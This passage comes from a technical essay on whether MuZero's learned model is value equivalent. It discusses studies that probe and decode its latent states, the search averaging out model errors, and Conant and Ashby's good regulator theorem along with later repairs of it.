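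Voelcker and colleagues ran similar tests with the corrected loss. In 1,000 small random environments, it reliably gave the lowest value errors except when transitions were nearly deterministic. On seven control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs, the correction clearly improved a MuZero-style agent on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. Models that draw random outcomes outperformed deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator has no randomness. They suggest that randomness in the model makes the value function less likely to exploit the model's errors.

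### Why a deterministic model may not be enough

A deterministic model can be sufficient in a random environment only under certain conditions. Both *λ-models* and the 2025 paper prove that a deterministic function can always output a latent state with the right average value, provided that the value changes continuously across a connected set of latent states. If two states are worth 0 and 1, for example, some latent state between them is worth 0.6. The proof covers only one step and doesn't show that training will find such a function.

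Over several steps, the recorded actions can reveal what happened. In the machine example, the merged latent state after one run has the correct value of 4. But the operator runs only a working machine, so every recorded second run earned 4. The loss therefore trains the model to predict a reward of 4 for running again, although running the machine without checking it would earn only 2 on average. A search that looked ahead to the second run would value the merged state at 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, although the best choice without checking is worth 3.5. It would value the first run at 7 instead of 6.

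The consistency loss in agents such as EfficientZero can cause a further error. If an action has several possible outcomes, the loss pulls the predicted latent state towards the average of their encodings, and the value of that average encoding may differ from the average value of the outcomes. Suppose two equally likely outcomes, both worth 1, have encodings −1 and 1. The average encoding is 0, which may not encode any real state, and the value network could assign it any value. In general, the value of the average encoding equals the average value only if value is a linear function of the encoding.

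Tian and colleagues' guarantee for a MuZero-style learner in linear quadratic Gaussian control shows that random noise need not cause these problems. The noise is harmless in their setting because it adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action. Suppose the cost is the square of a position, and noise with variance 1 disturbs the position after each action. If an action puts the position at 3 on average, the expected cost is 9 + 1 = 10, and if it puts it at 5, the expected cost is 25 + 1 = 26. A deterministic model that ignored the noise would predict 9 and 25. It would be wrong by 1 in both cases but still rank the actions correctly. In Go, a single unlucky reply can change the value of a position completely, and a deterministic model's errors need not be the same for every move.

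Tian and colleagues' learner also collects its data by acting at random, so the data covers its full range of actions. In a linear system, the effects of a few independent actions determine the effects of all the others. MuZero, by contrast, mostly records moves it already rates highly, and a neural network has no comparable rule for extending what it learns from those moves to the others.

### Is accuracy near the current policy enough?

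The bound for MuZero's loss covers only the behaviour policy, so we should expect larger errors on actions that policy rarely takes. This answers part of He and colleagues' criticism, but the models also had errors on the behaviour policy itself. The bound is loose enough to allow these errors, but they are still evidence against calling the trained models value equivalent. He and colleagues present their results as a warning to anyone who builds an agent on the principle of value equivalence.

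A stronger defence is that MuZero doesn't need to evaluate all policies at once. Its search finds a slightly better policy than the current one, the agent plays that policy, and training on the new data corrects the model in the states the agent now visits. The experiments fit this account. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training, shallow searches were often enough, and most of the benefit of search came during training. The Cart Pole and Lunar Lander agents kept improving even though their early models evaluated their later policies inaccurately.

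MuZero's model is unreliable for policies that differ much from its current one, so it has to play more games after each small improvement. He and colleagues argue that this limits how efficiently it uses data. An agent with a perfect model and unlimited time to plan could find the best policy without playing another game. MuZero's approach could also fail when a better policy differs from the current one in many actions and no smaller change earns more reward. Its score of 0 in *Montezuma's Revenge* might be an example, although an agent that rarely finds a reward would struggle even with an accurate model.

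MuZero is therefore weaker evidence for value equivalence as a standard of good modelling than its scores suggest. It plays extremely well even though its model is not PVE for every deterministic policy and is only roughly accurate for a narrow and changing set of policies. A policy prior and a value network compensate for many of the model's errors. So MuZero's success can't show what a fully value-equivalent model would achieve, or that the model alone contains what good control requires.

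He and colleagues suggest that a consistency or reconstruction loss might help the model generalise when data is scarce, but their results cover only the basic MuZero loss. When Hamrick and colleagues added reconstruction to MuZero, the model became slightly more accurate, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same.

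## What do MuZero's latent states record about the environment?

Researchers investigate how much of a game MuZero's latent states record by trying to recover known facts about the game, such as the position of a ball, from the numbers in a latent state. The conclusions they can draw depend on the method they use. The value errors that He and colleagues measured don't reveal how much the states record, because a model could store the whole board and still estimate values poorly, or estimate them perfectly with most of the board left out.

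### What a probe can show

A probe is a small predictor that takes a latent state and outputs a fact about the environment. Suppose a network encodes frames from the machine operator's camera, and we want to know whether its latent states record the time on the wall clock. We would collect many latent states, pair each with the time shown in its frame, fit a probe to most of the pairs and test it on the rest.

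Researchers fit a probe to the frozen network after training has ended, so the probe can't change the latent states. A decoder trained jointly with the network, like Dreamer's, can push the network to store whatever the decoder has to reconstruct.

When the fact is a number, such as a position, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

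A perfect probe has an R² of 1, a probe that does only as well as always guessing the average has an R² of 0, and a worse one has a negative R². If a ball is at 10, 20, 30 and 40 in four frames and the probe predicts 12, 18, 33 and 39, its squared errors add up to 18. Always guessing the average, 25, gives a total of 500, so R² is 1 − 18/500, or about 0.96.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent state, while a nonlinear probe is usually a small neural network. Suppose a latent state has two numbers, each 1 or −1, and the machine works exactly when they are equal. No weighted sum separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe can't get every case right, but a small neural network can. A nonlinear probe can find information that a linear one misses, but if it is powerful enough, it can also compute facts that the original network never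 did.

Probe scores also need baselines, because even an untrained network passes on some of its input and some facts are easy to read from the raw observation. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) makes both comparisons for two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND. These models learn Atari games by generating the screens that follow each action, so their training requires them to record what is visible. Zhang fitted frozen probes to 10,000 frames per game and took the true positions from the console's memory. The table shows R² for linear probes on *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The scores for IRIS and DIAMOND are from each model's best-scoring layer.

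| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Probes can read the paddle and the game score almost perfectly from both models, but they can read them just as well from the raw pixels, so those results show only that the models kept the information. The ball's position is more informative because a linear probe can't read it from the pixels, even though the ball is visible there. An encoder can't add information that its input lacks, but it can make the information already there easier to read. Nonlinear probes raised the probe score for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 in both models.

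Even a high score doesn't show that a model uses the information. Zhang tested this by shifting IRIS's internal numbers along the direction that a probe had found for the ball or the paddle and measuring how much the model's next prediction changed. Larger shifts changed the prediction more, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. However, the study doesn't compare them with random directions, and a large enough shift in almost any direction might disturb a network's output. It also measures only the size of the change, so a stronger test would check whether shifting the numbers toward a ball position further left makes the model draw the ball further left.

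### Why a detailed record is compatible with value equivalence

If a frozen probe could read the clock almost perfectly from MuZero's latent states, that would be consistent with value equivalence, which allows a model to track the clock or drop it. But MuZero's success would then be poor evidence that an agent can do without such details.

A value-equivalent model needs the features that affect reward, so finding one of them in the latent state is less informative. Only testing for an irrelevant feature, like the clock, can show whether the agent stores more than it has to.

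Unrolled latent states provide a better test of a world model than the starting state s⁰. A detail may be in s⁰ only because h passed it on from the real observation. But g produces s⁵ without any new observation, so if a probe can read the clock's new time from s⁵, the model must have predicted it.

### Encoded and unrolled paths

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) plots the latent states of small MuZero agents trained on Mountain Car, in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The true state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity, while the latent state has four or eight. The plots show the latent states along their top three principal components, the directions in which they vary most.

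Before training, almost all the latent states were in the same small region. By the end of training, they had spread into a curved sheet on which the original grid of positions and velocities was still largely recognisable, though stretched in some parts and compressed in others. Low-value states were on one side of the sheet and high-value states on the other, although many low-value states are next to high-value ones in the original grid.

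De Vries and colleagues interpret this layout as grouping states that the car can easily move between. But they note that such states have similar values in Mountain Car, so the agent may have grouped states by value. The model unsurprisingly preserved the grid, since position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the goal, and the task has no irrelevant feature that a value-equivalent model could have dropped.

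Their other main finding came from drawing one successful run's path through the latent space in two ways. For one path, they encoded each real state with h. For the other, they encoded only the starting state and then unrolled g along the same actions. The paths separated, and the unrolled one seemed to occupy a completely different region. They saw this in different experiments and in repeated runs.

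MuZero's basic loss allows this mismatch, but de Vries and colleagues worried that it would make planning unstable and prevent the network from applying what it learns about encoded states to unrolled ones. They tried adding each of two penalties to the loss:

- A "contrastive" penalty on the squared distance between the unrolled latent state and h's encoding of the state that the car really reached. This is similar to Ye and colleagues' consistency loss.
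- A decoder penalty on the error in rebuilding the true observation from the unrolled latent state.

Both penalties brought the paths closer together, especially the contrastive one. In Mountain Car, the agents with penalties learned faster than basic MuZero, but all eventually reached the same performance. In Cart Pole, the basic agent solved the task in about 75% of runs, and neither penalty helped reliably. The researchers suggest that the penalties help most when rewards are rare, as in Mountain Car, because the basic loss then provides little information for organising the latent states.

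The Mountain Car agents were also tested "blindfolded", seeing the true state only at intervals. All of them, including the basic one, still solved the task with up to 10 steps between observations, although training had unrolled the model for only three. One agent with the contrastive penalty succeeded even with 200 steps between observations. So the unrolled states supported good decisions even where they looked nothing like the encoded ones. This evidence is limited because it comes from a single run of each agent and the car's movements are simple.

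### Adding a decoder to the training

Plots of latent states are hard to interpret in environments more complex than the car-in-a-valley task. A decoder can instead turn a latent state back into a board or a screen. The two most thorough decoder studies trained the decoder together with MuZero, so they tested an altered agent.

Hamrick and colleagues added a decoder in five environments. It was trained to predict future pixels in Minipacman and Sokoban, and the measurements the agent receives in three simulated control tasks. The final scores hardly changed, but they began to climb sooner in every environment except Humanoid, one of the control tasks.

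The decoder had its largest effect in Acrobot, on agents that used search only to produce training targets. These agents earned almost no reward without the decoder but learned to earn reward with it. Hamrick and colleagues infer that the basic loss had produced a model too poor to assign credit over several steps without errors building up.

The scores may be unchanged because MuZero already stored most of what the decoder needed, or because it stored extra details without any loss in performance. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

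In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) used a decoder to examine MuZero models trained separately on five games: 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five stones in a row, here on a 15 × 15 board), *Breakout*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Pong*. Training unrolled each model for five steps. The decoder had to rebuild the input features for a board position or, for an Atari game, the current screen.

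The decoder's loss had a weight of 1 for the board games and 25 for the Atari games, whose screens are harder to reconstruct. The Atari agents also had a consistency loss. For comparison, Guei and colleagues trained agents with the same settings but without the decoder loss, so the Atari comparison agents still had the consistency loss in addition to MuZero's basic loss.

| Game | Decoder weight | Consistency loss | Strength with decoder | Strength without decoder |
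|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | 1 | no | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1 | no | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| *Breakout* | 25 | yes | 359 | 383 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 25 | yes | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| *Pong* | 25 | yes | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The board-game figures are Elo ratings, where a lead of 89 points means winning about 62% of games. The Atari figures are average scores. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect overall playing strength, which agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' result. The differences in the table are also small compared with the variation Guei and colleagues found in Go, where ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 across eight combinations of decoder weight and consistency loss, with no clear trend.

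### Redrawing boards and screens

Guei and colleagues compared the decoder's images with the true observations, for encoded latent states and for states unrolled by 1, 5, 10 or 20 steps.

| Game | From encoded states | After unrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | accurate | reliable for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
| Gomoku | several blurry stones in the wrong places | reliable for a few steps, blurry by 20 |
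| *Breakout* | outlines correct, ball missing | paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | moving objects unclear | Pac-Man, ghosts and score can blur |
| *Pong* | ball visible but blurry | ball and score can blur |

These pictures came from positions like those in the final stage of training. The decoder did worse on positions from the earliest games, which the final agent rarely reached. Some decoded Go and Gomoku boards showed blurry stones that weren't there, and some decoded Atari screens were missing bricks, ghosts or the ball.

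The missing ball in *Breakout* shows why a failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the latent state lacks something. An agent that averages 359 points has to return the ball reliably, so its latent state almost certainly records something about where the ball is. But the ball covers only a few of the picture's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out hardly affects the decoder's loss. A frozen probe for the ball's position, like Zhang's, would test this more directly.

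Picture quality also depended on the training settings. In *Breakout*, the pictures were mostly wrong when the decoder weight was 15 or less, and much clearer with the consistency loss than without it. In Go, lower decoder weights led to misplaced stones in one local pattern, while the consistency loss made almost no difference. Playing strength did not track either the weights or picture quality. So the pictures partly reflect what Guei and colleagues trained the network to draw, and can't show what it would have stored without a decoder.

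The researchers then unrolled the model from the first position of a game to the last and compared the decoded observations with the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded observations stayed close to the real ones, despite some mistakes. The researchers take this as a sign that the dynamics function has learned the rules. In the Atari games, the two sequences matched only when the model had unrolled for five steps, the number used in training.

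The games themselves probably account for some of this difference. Players never remove stones in Gomoku, so the moves determine the whole board. Since g receives both players' moves, it only has to add one stone per step to keep track of the board. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, g receives the player's actions but not the ghosts'. Guei and colleagues instead emphasise that Atari screens are visually more complex.

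They also measured the errors in the unrolled latent states, policies, values and rewards, using 500 recent games and 500 early ones for each game type. The errors generally grew with unrolling, in line with He and colleagues' results, and were larger for the early games. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, though, they levelled off after about 100 steps.

### Beyond the end of the game

MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game, so some of its latent states correspond to positions that can't exist. Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree into boards. The boards were clear for legal positions and blurry for illegal ones, such as a position with a stone on an occupied point or one reached after a player had already won.

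The values were much more stable. In one branch, White completed a row of five after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Guei and colleagues also unrolled the model through 500 games and for 100 steps past the end of each. The predicted value stayed close to the real result for about 10 of those extra steps, although training had unrolled the model only five steps at a time.

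These latent states match no real board, but they still record who won, which the search needs. The blur in the decoded pictures may also come from the decoder, which never trained on pictures of impossible positions.

Such states become more common near the end of a game and in larger searches, because the search runs out of legal moves to explore. MuZero would probably play badly in the closing moves if the values of these states were wrong, so the stable values help explain why it doesn't.

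### Can search cancel the errors?

Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero plays well even with often inaccurate unrolled states because planning corrects many of the errors. The search averages the values of all the nodes beyond an action, so overestimates and underestimates can cancel. For example, if the errors at four nodes are 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, their average size is 0.2, but the average of the four values is exactly right.

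To test this, the researchers took sequences of N consecutive positions from real games. For each sequence, they compared the average value predicted from the encoded positions with the average predicted from the unrolled states. They used N of 1, 15 and 30, which in the board games match the average depths of search trees with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations, respectively.

| Game | Effect of averaging over more steps |
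|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | the error falls significantly |
| Gomoku | similar to Go, with the error levelling off at around 0.2 |
| *Pong* | almost no change, with the values consistently too high or too low by a limited amount |

They then connect this to a theorem about UCT, a simpler version of MuZero's search. The theorem proves that UCT's chance of picking the wrong action shrinks to zero as the number of simulations grows. In MuZero's case, the average value that the search finds for action i is

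average value = μᵢ + Δᵢ

where μᵢ is the action's true value and Δᵢ is the average error of the model's predictions. If Δᵢ shrinks to zero, the theorem still holds and the search should still find the best action.

For this argument, Guei and colleagues assume that the error of a single prediction tends to grow with each unrolled step, and that the average error tends to shrink as the search averages over more predictions. They draw both assumptions from their own plots. The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to support.

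The plots also support it only indirectly. They average along single sequences of moves from real games, but a search tree also contains many moves that nobody would play, and He and colleagues found larger errors on unlikely actions. The plots measure error against the model's own value for the encoded position, so they miss mistakes that the value network also makes on real positions. In *Pong*, averaging didn't reduce the error.

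An error may do no harm if it is the same for every action. But if the model overestimates only one bad action, a longer search won't correct the mistake and may explore that action even more.

Guei and colleagues also varied the number of simulations per move. Go and Gomoku agents played better with more simulations, while *Pong* agents scored the same with any number because they had already mastered the game. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. The researchers suggest that accumulated value errors harmed the search.

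So averaging probably helps in the board games, where the model is more accurate, but it doesn't correct errors in general. MuZero's strength could also come from the policy prior keeping the search away from the model's mistakes, as He et al. propose.

### Information that the planner can't use

Other recent studies of learned models have used frozen probes, and they show that a high probe score may reveal little about planning. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a decoder or rewards. It encodes each frame as 192 numbers and learns to predict the next frame's encoding. A second loss spreads the encodings out so that they don't all become the same.

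One of Maes and colleagues' tests was PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. A linear probe's predictions correlated with the true values at 0.97 for the agent's location, 0.99 for the block's location and 0.90 for the block's angle. Nonlinear probes reached at least 0.99 on all three. The researchers could also redraw the scene with a separate decoder that had no effect on the encodings. A model can therefore record a lot about a scene without a loss for reconstructing the observation.

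LeWorldModel doesn't record everything, however. In a task with a robot arm and a cube, a nonlinear probe's predictions of the arm's joint speeds had a correlation of only 0.39 with the true speeds, compared with 0.85 for DINO-WM, a model built on a large pretrained image encoder. So the frames contain information about speed that LeWorldModel's much smaller encoding largely leaves out.

We can't assume that MuZero's latent states are as detailed as LeWorldModel's. LeWorldModel's loss doesn't include reward, so the model has no way to separate relevant details from irrelevant ones, and the loss term that spreads out its encodings discourages it from discarding variation. MuZero's basic loss doesn't include a term like that.

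LeWorldModel also shows that equal probe scores don't guarantee equally good planning. In a simple two-room navigation task, it matched or beat a similar model called PLDM on every probe but planned worse. Maes and colleagues suggest that the cause is the dynamics model or the planning procedure, since the latent states contained the relevant information.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied this gap in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* by training variants of LeWorldModel. The planner for these models tries many sequences of actions and ranks them by how close the predicted final latent state is to the encoding of a goal image. Planning therefore depends on distances in the latent space, which a probe doesn't measure.

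Suppose a latent state has two numbers, one for the block's distance from its target and one for the time on a clock, and the goal is (0, 0). One plan ends at (1, 3), with the block 1 cm from the target. Another ends at (2, 0), with the block 2 cm away. The squared distances to the goal are 10 and 4, so the planner chooses the second plan, even though it leaves the block farther from the target. A linear probe would still recover the block's distance perfectly.

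Wang and colleagues trained variants of their model with different extra prediction tasks. One also had to predict the action that led from one encoding to the next. Another had to predict both this action and the next action that a demonstration took towards a goal. A third had these two tasks and also estimated reward and value, although they note that these estimates had the wrong targets. They also trained a model without the loss that spreads out the encodings.

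The rank correlation in the table shows how well the planner's ordering of 64 random plans matched their real outcomes in PushT.

| Model | R² for the state | R² for the action between frames | R² for the action towards the goal | Rank correlation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 49.3% |
| with action prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 64.0% |
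| with all four extra predictions | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 71.3% |
| with both action predictions | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 92.7% |
| without the spreading loss | −6.14 | 0.14 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 2.0% |

Among the first four models, each probe's score varied by no more than about 0.03, while success rates varied by 43 percentage points. The probe scores distinguished only the model whose encodings had collapsed. The rank correlation tracked success more closely, but it stayed about the same when success rose from 64.0% to 92.7%.

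The gap in success rates also depends on the amount of training. These figures come from models trained for one pass through the data. After ten passes, the best variant succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with a published 96% for LeWorldModel. Wang and colleagues did only one training run per variant, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

MuZero's planner doesn't use distances between latent states. Its search relies on f, a neural network that can learn to read values from states arranged in many different ways, so MuZero probably avoids this problem. Probe results still call for caution, because a fact that a probe can read from a latent state may not affect f's output. Kim says a common mistake in evaluating world models is to treat probe results as evidence of planning ability, and recommends testing latent states by using them for control.

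### The missing test

No published study seems to fit frozen probes to a MuZero trained only on its reward, value and policy losses. De Vries and colleagues plotted the latent states of such agents, but in a task with no irrelevant features. Hamrick and colleagues and Guei and colleagues used decoders, but these changed the latent states.

Ye and colleagues came closest to testing this with a decoder fitted after training. In the agent without the consistency loss, the decoder failed to reconstruct the screen from unrolled states, which suggests that these states lose much of the information in the output of the encoder h. But if the decoder learned only from encoded states, it might also fail on unrolled states that hold the same information in a different region of the latent space. De Vries and colleagues saw this kind of mismatch. Separate probes for encoded and unrolled states would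 avoid this problem.

Alver and Precup's grid with two rooms would suit such a test, because the coloured balls in the lower room never affect the task. Researchers could train MuZero on its basic loss, freeze it and fit probes for the balls' positions to s⁰ and s⁵. They would also need probes on the raw grid and on an untrained copy of the network for comparison. The balls would have to move predictably, since no model could work out from s⁰ where randomly moving balls would be five steps later.

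## What does the good regulator theorem prove, and does MuZero meet it?

Conant and Ashby's theorem concerns only how a regulator's responses depend on the system it regulates, not latent states or any other internal part of the regulator. Better probes would show what MuZero's latent states record, so they wouldn't show whether MuZero satisfies the theorem. Later researchers have tried to extend the theorem to a claim about what a regulator must store.

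### Regulation as predictable outcomes

Conant and Ashby illustrate regulation with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. Disturbances such as the wind and the angle of the bird's flight affect the system, which consists of the bird and the gun. The regulator is the part of the hunter's brain that responds. The state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together determine the outcome, Z:

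Z = ψ(R, S)

A good regulator might be one whose outcomes always fall in a chosen set, such as the set of hits, or one that keeps a measured quantity close to a target. Conant and Ashby mention both definitions but use another, in which the best regulator makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

H(Z) = − Σ p(z) · log p(z)

Entropy is 0 when the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied. Conant and Ashby chose it because it works even for outcomes that people can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

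Outcomes can have low entropy and still be undesirable. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats the example of a thermostat that almost always holds a room at 350°F, which counts as very good regulation by Conant and Ashby's measure.

### Four disturbances and two responses

Suppose a storeroom has a unit that can either heat or cool it, and four kinds of weather are equally likely.

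| Weather | Result of heating | Result of cooling |
|---|---|---|
| frost | mild | freezing |
| cold wind | mild | chilly |
| sunshine | hot | mild |
| heatwave | scorching | mild |

The best regulator heats in frost and cold wind and cools in sunshine and heatwaves. The room is then always mild, so the entropy is 0. If the regulator instead tosses a coin when there is frost, the room is mild with probability 7/8 and freezing with probability 1/8, and the entropy rises to 0.54 bits.

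Conant and Ashby's proof generalises this comparison. Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, and the two lead to different outcomes. One of these outcomes is at least as common overall as the other, and always choosing the response that leads to it would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy. So the best regulator must get a single outcome from each state.

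It might still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. If cooling also kept the room mild in a cold wind, tossing a coin on windy days would do no harm. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex, since fixing one response for each state would work just as well. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has a mapping h from states to responses:

R = h(S)

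"Simplest" here means only that the regulator doesn't randomise, so even a large neural network could qualify. As Virgo and colleagues point out, the theorem covers only some optimal regulators, although the original paper's title refers to every good regulator.

### What counts as a model in the theorem

Conant and Ashby call the mapping h a model of the system. In the storeroom, h merges frost with cold wind and sunshine with heatwaves. If we know only that the unit is heating, we can't tell which kind of cold weather it is responding to. If heating kept the room mild in all four kinds of weather, the simplest optimal regulator could heat all the time, and its response would carry no information about the weather.

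The mapping also doesn't have to predict anything. The regulator can work perfectly without storing the fact that cooling the room during a frost would freeze it, or that a heatwave usually follows sunshine. A world model in the usual sense would approximate ψ, the rule that turns states and responses into outcomes. The designer may need to know ψ to find the best mapping, but the finished regulator needs only the mapping.

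Conant and Ashby claim more in their abstract, where they describe the regulator as isomorphic with the system. An isomorphism normally pairs the parts of two things one to one and preserves their structure, which the storeroom's mapping doesn't do. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map that gets only the connections right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They admitted that almost any claim about models could be made true by adjusting the definitions, but thought their own case was worth stating.

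### Is a fixed response evidence of a model?

Richens and colleagues make the main criticism. They read the theorem as showing that, under strong assumptions, an agent that minimises entropy must have a deterministic policy, which they don't consider meaningful evidence that the agent has a model. Their own theorem instead shows how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that can pursue many goals. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a regulator that copies the system's state as its response. This regulator would count as a model of the system however complex the system was.

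One defence is to accept a broad meaning of "model". *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuum from full internal models, which encode states and how actions change them, to implicit or embodied ones. Its examples include the nematode *C. elegans*, whose nervous system mostly follows preset transitions between movements and decides between them at a few points. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts the theorem entirely and counts a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature in the relevant sense. It objects to using the theorem to argue that good regulators must be conscious.

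If a thermostat has a model, we learn little about an agent by finding out that it has one too. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* argues that a thermostat regulates a room without modelling anything, and that ordinary control systems fall outside the theorem. The commenter and the theorem's defenders seem to agree about how a thermostat works but disagree about what "model" means.

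A thermostat responds to the temperature it is trying to control, whereas Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to the state of the system and never sees the outcome. Conant and Ashby thought their theorem covered feedback too, but considered feedback inferior because something has to go wrong before the regulator can respond. A cow, by contrast, senses cold air on its skin and generates heat before its blood cools. In a comment on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth says the theorem still holds for feedback control but becomes trivial.

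Other defenders want the theorem to require a richer model. In *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) propose using the theorem to design AI systems. They describe good regulation as a one-to-one mapping between the states of the regulator and those of the system, and suggest that a world model needs enough states to match the system but not so many that it becomes ambiguous. This may be a sensible guideline, but it goes beyond the theorem, since the storeroom's regulator handles four disturbances perfectly with two responses.

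The paper has also influenced work that doesn't rely on its proof. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) uses the idea that a model is an isomorphism as a reference point for its own definition. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield revisits the paper with modern information theory and treats today's research on complex systems as a revival of cybernetics.

### MuZero and a model-free policy under the original theorem

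The machine from earlier sections shows how far the original theorem is from reinforcement learning. If the outcome is the reward and the machine may be working or faulty, the operator who always repairs has the lowest outcome entropy, because the reward is always −1. But always repairing has a value of −2 in both conditions, compared with 6 and 2 for the best policy. This operator chooses the same action in both conditions, and still counts as a model of the machine under the theorem.

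Conant and Ashby also treat the frequency of each state as given, so the regulator's actions can't affect it. This fits the storeroom, whose unit can't change the weather, but not Go, where a player's moves help determine which positions come up later, or the machine example, where running the machine can break it.

If we set these differences aside, we can ask only whether an agent's action is a function of the state. The model-free operator, who stores four numbers and always picks the action with the higher number, meets this condition. MuZero samples its moves from the visit counts of its search, so it meets the condition only if we make it always choose the most-visited move.

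MuZero would also meet the original theorem's condition without its dynamics function. If we deleted the learned model and let the policy prior choose the moves, the agent's action would still be a function of what it sees, and it would still play Atari well. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish a value-equivalent agent from a model-free one, and meeting its condition is no evidence for or against value equivalence.

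### Regulators that can't see the state

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages, first giving the regulator an input X, such as a camera image, instead of direct access to the state. If the image determines the state exactly, the original proof still works, and the result is less trivial because the simplest optimal regulator must now respond only to the state and ignore everything else in the image. Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby intended this version.

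If the image leaves some doubt, the regulator can use the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the image. Wentworth also replaces low entropy with high expected utility, which is closer to what MuZero maximises. For an image x, the best response r maximises

Σₛ P(s | x) · u(r, s)

where u is the utility of giving response r in state s. The image affects this sum only through the posterior, so two images with the same posterior have the same best responses. A regulator that responded differently to them would be unnecessarily complex in Conant and Ashby's sense. The simplest optimal regulator therefore behaves exactly like one that works out the posterior, throws away the image and then decides.

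Suppose the operator's camera is blurred today but will be clear from tomorrow, and today's image gives a probability p that the machine is working. Running the machine is worth 6 if it is working and 1 if it is faulty, an average of 1 + 5p. Repairing it is worth 2, so the operator should run it whenever p is above 0.2. Two images that both give p = 0.7 should lead to the same action, even if the clock on the wall shows different times.

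Wentworth wasn't sure whether the result also holds for minimum entropy, because the best response to one input then depends on the responses to the others. If one of two equally likely images always leads to a hot room and the other always leads to a cold one, the entropy is 0 for each image but 1 bit overall. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that the result does hold. If a regulator randomises between two responses that lead to different distributions of outcomes, it could lower the overall entropy by always giving one of them.

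The same post stresses that all these results are behavioural. They constrain which response goes with which input, but a regulator could satisfy them with a table that lists a response for every image. The model-free operator also satisfies this version if it is trained to choose the right action for each image. So does an optimal value-equivalent planner, if it responds to irrelevant details in the same way every time.

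Trained networks may not meet even this condition. Alver and Precup's regular agent failed when irrelevant balls disappeared or changed colour, so it treated some images differently even though they called for the same action.

### Storing information before the task is known

In Wentworth's final version, the regulator receives an input, chooses what to keep in a memory M, and loses the rest. It then receives a later input Y, which determines its task, and has to respond using only M and Y.

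Suppose the operator sees one image in the morning and keeps only a note about it. Running the machine that afternoon earns 4 if it is working and nothing otherwise. A customer may instead offer a fixed payment to rent the machine, but the operator learns the amount only after writing the note.

| Chance that the machine works | Average earnings from running it | If the offer is 1 | If the offer is 3 |
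|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | rent | rent |
| 0.5 | 2 | run | rent |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | run | run |

If the customer always offers 1, the note only has to distinguish the lowest chance from the other two. If the offer could be 1 or 3, each row needs a different plan, so the note has to distinguish all three chances. The words "red", "amber" and "green" would work as well as the numbers, because the operator only needs to know which chance each word stands for.

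In the general proof, images with the same posterior have the same best plan for every possible task, so the shortest possible note won't distinguish them. Images with different posteriors require different responses in at least one task, so the note must distinguish them. The notes therefore match the posteriors one to one, and in this sense the memory must be a model of the system's state.

The theorem holds under four conditions:

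- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, and the regulator has to keep the earlier information until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can without losing performance.
- For any two posteriors that the earlier input can produce, the later input can set at least one task in which the best responses differ.

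Wentworth simplifies the proof by assuming only one optimal plan, but argues that the conclusion doesn't depend on this assumption. Without a penalty on storage, the memory would still have to distinguish every posterior, but it could also record details that no task needs.

The last condition is hard to meet. If the system includes the clock, two posteriors can differ only about the time. No offer in the example depends on the time, so the condition fails and the note can leave the clock out. If a customer might bet on whether the clock shows an even minute, the note has to record whether the minute is even.

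### What MuZero has to store

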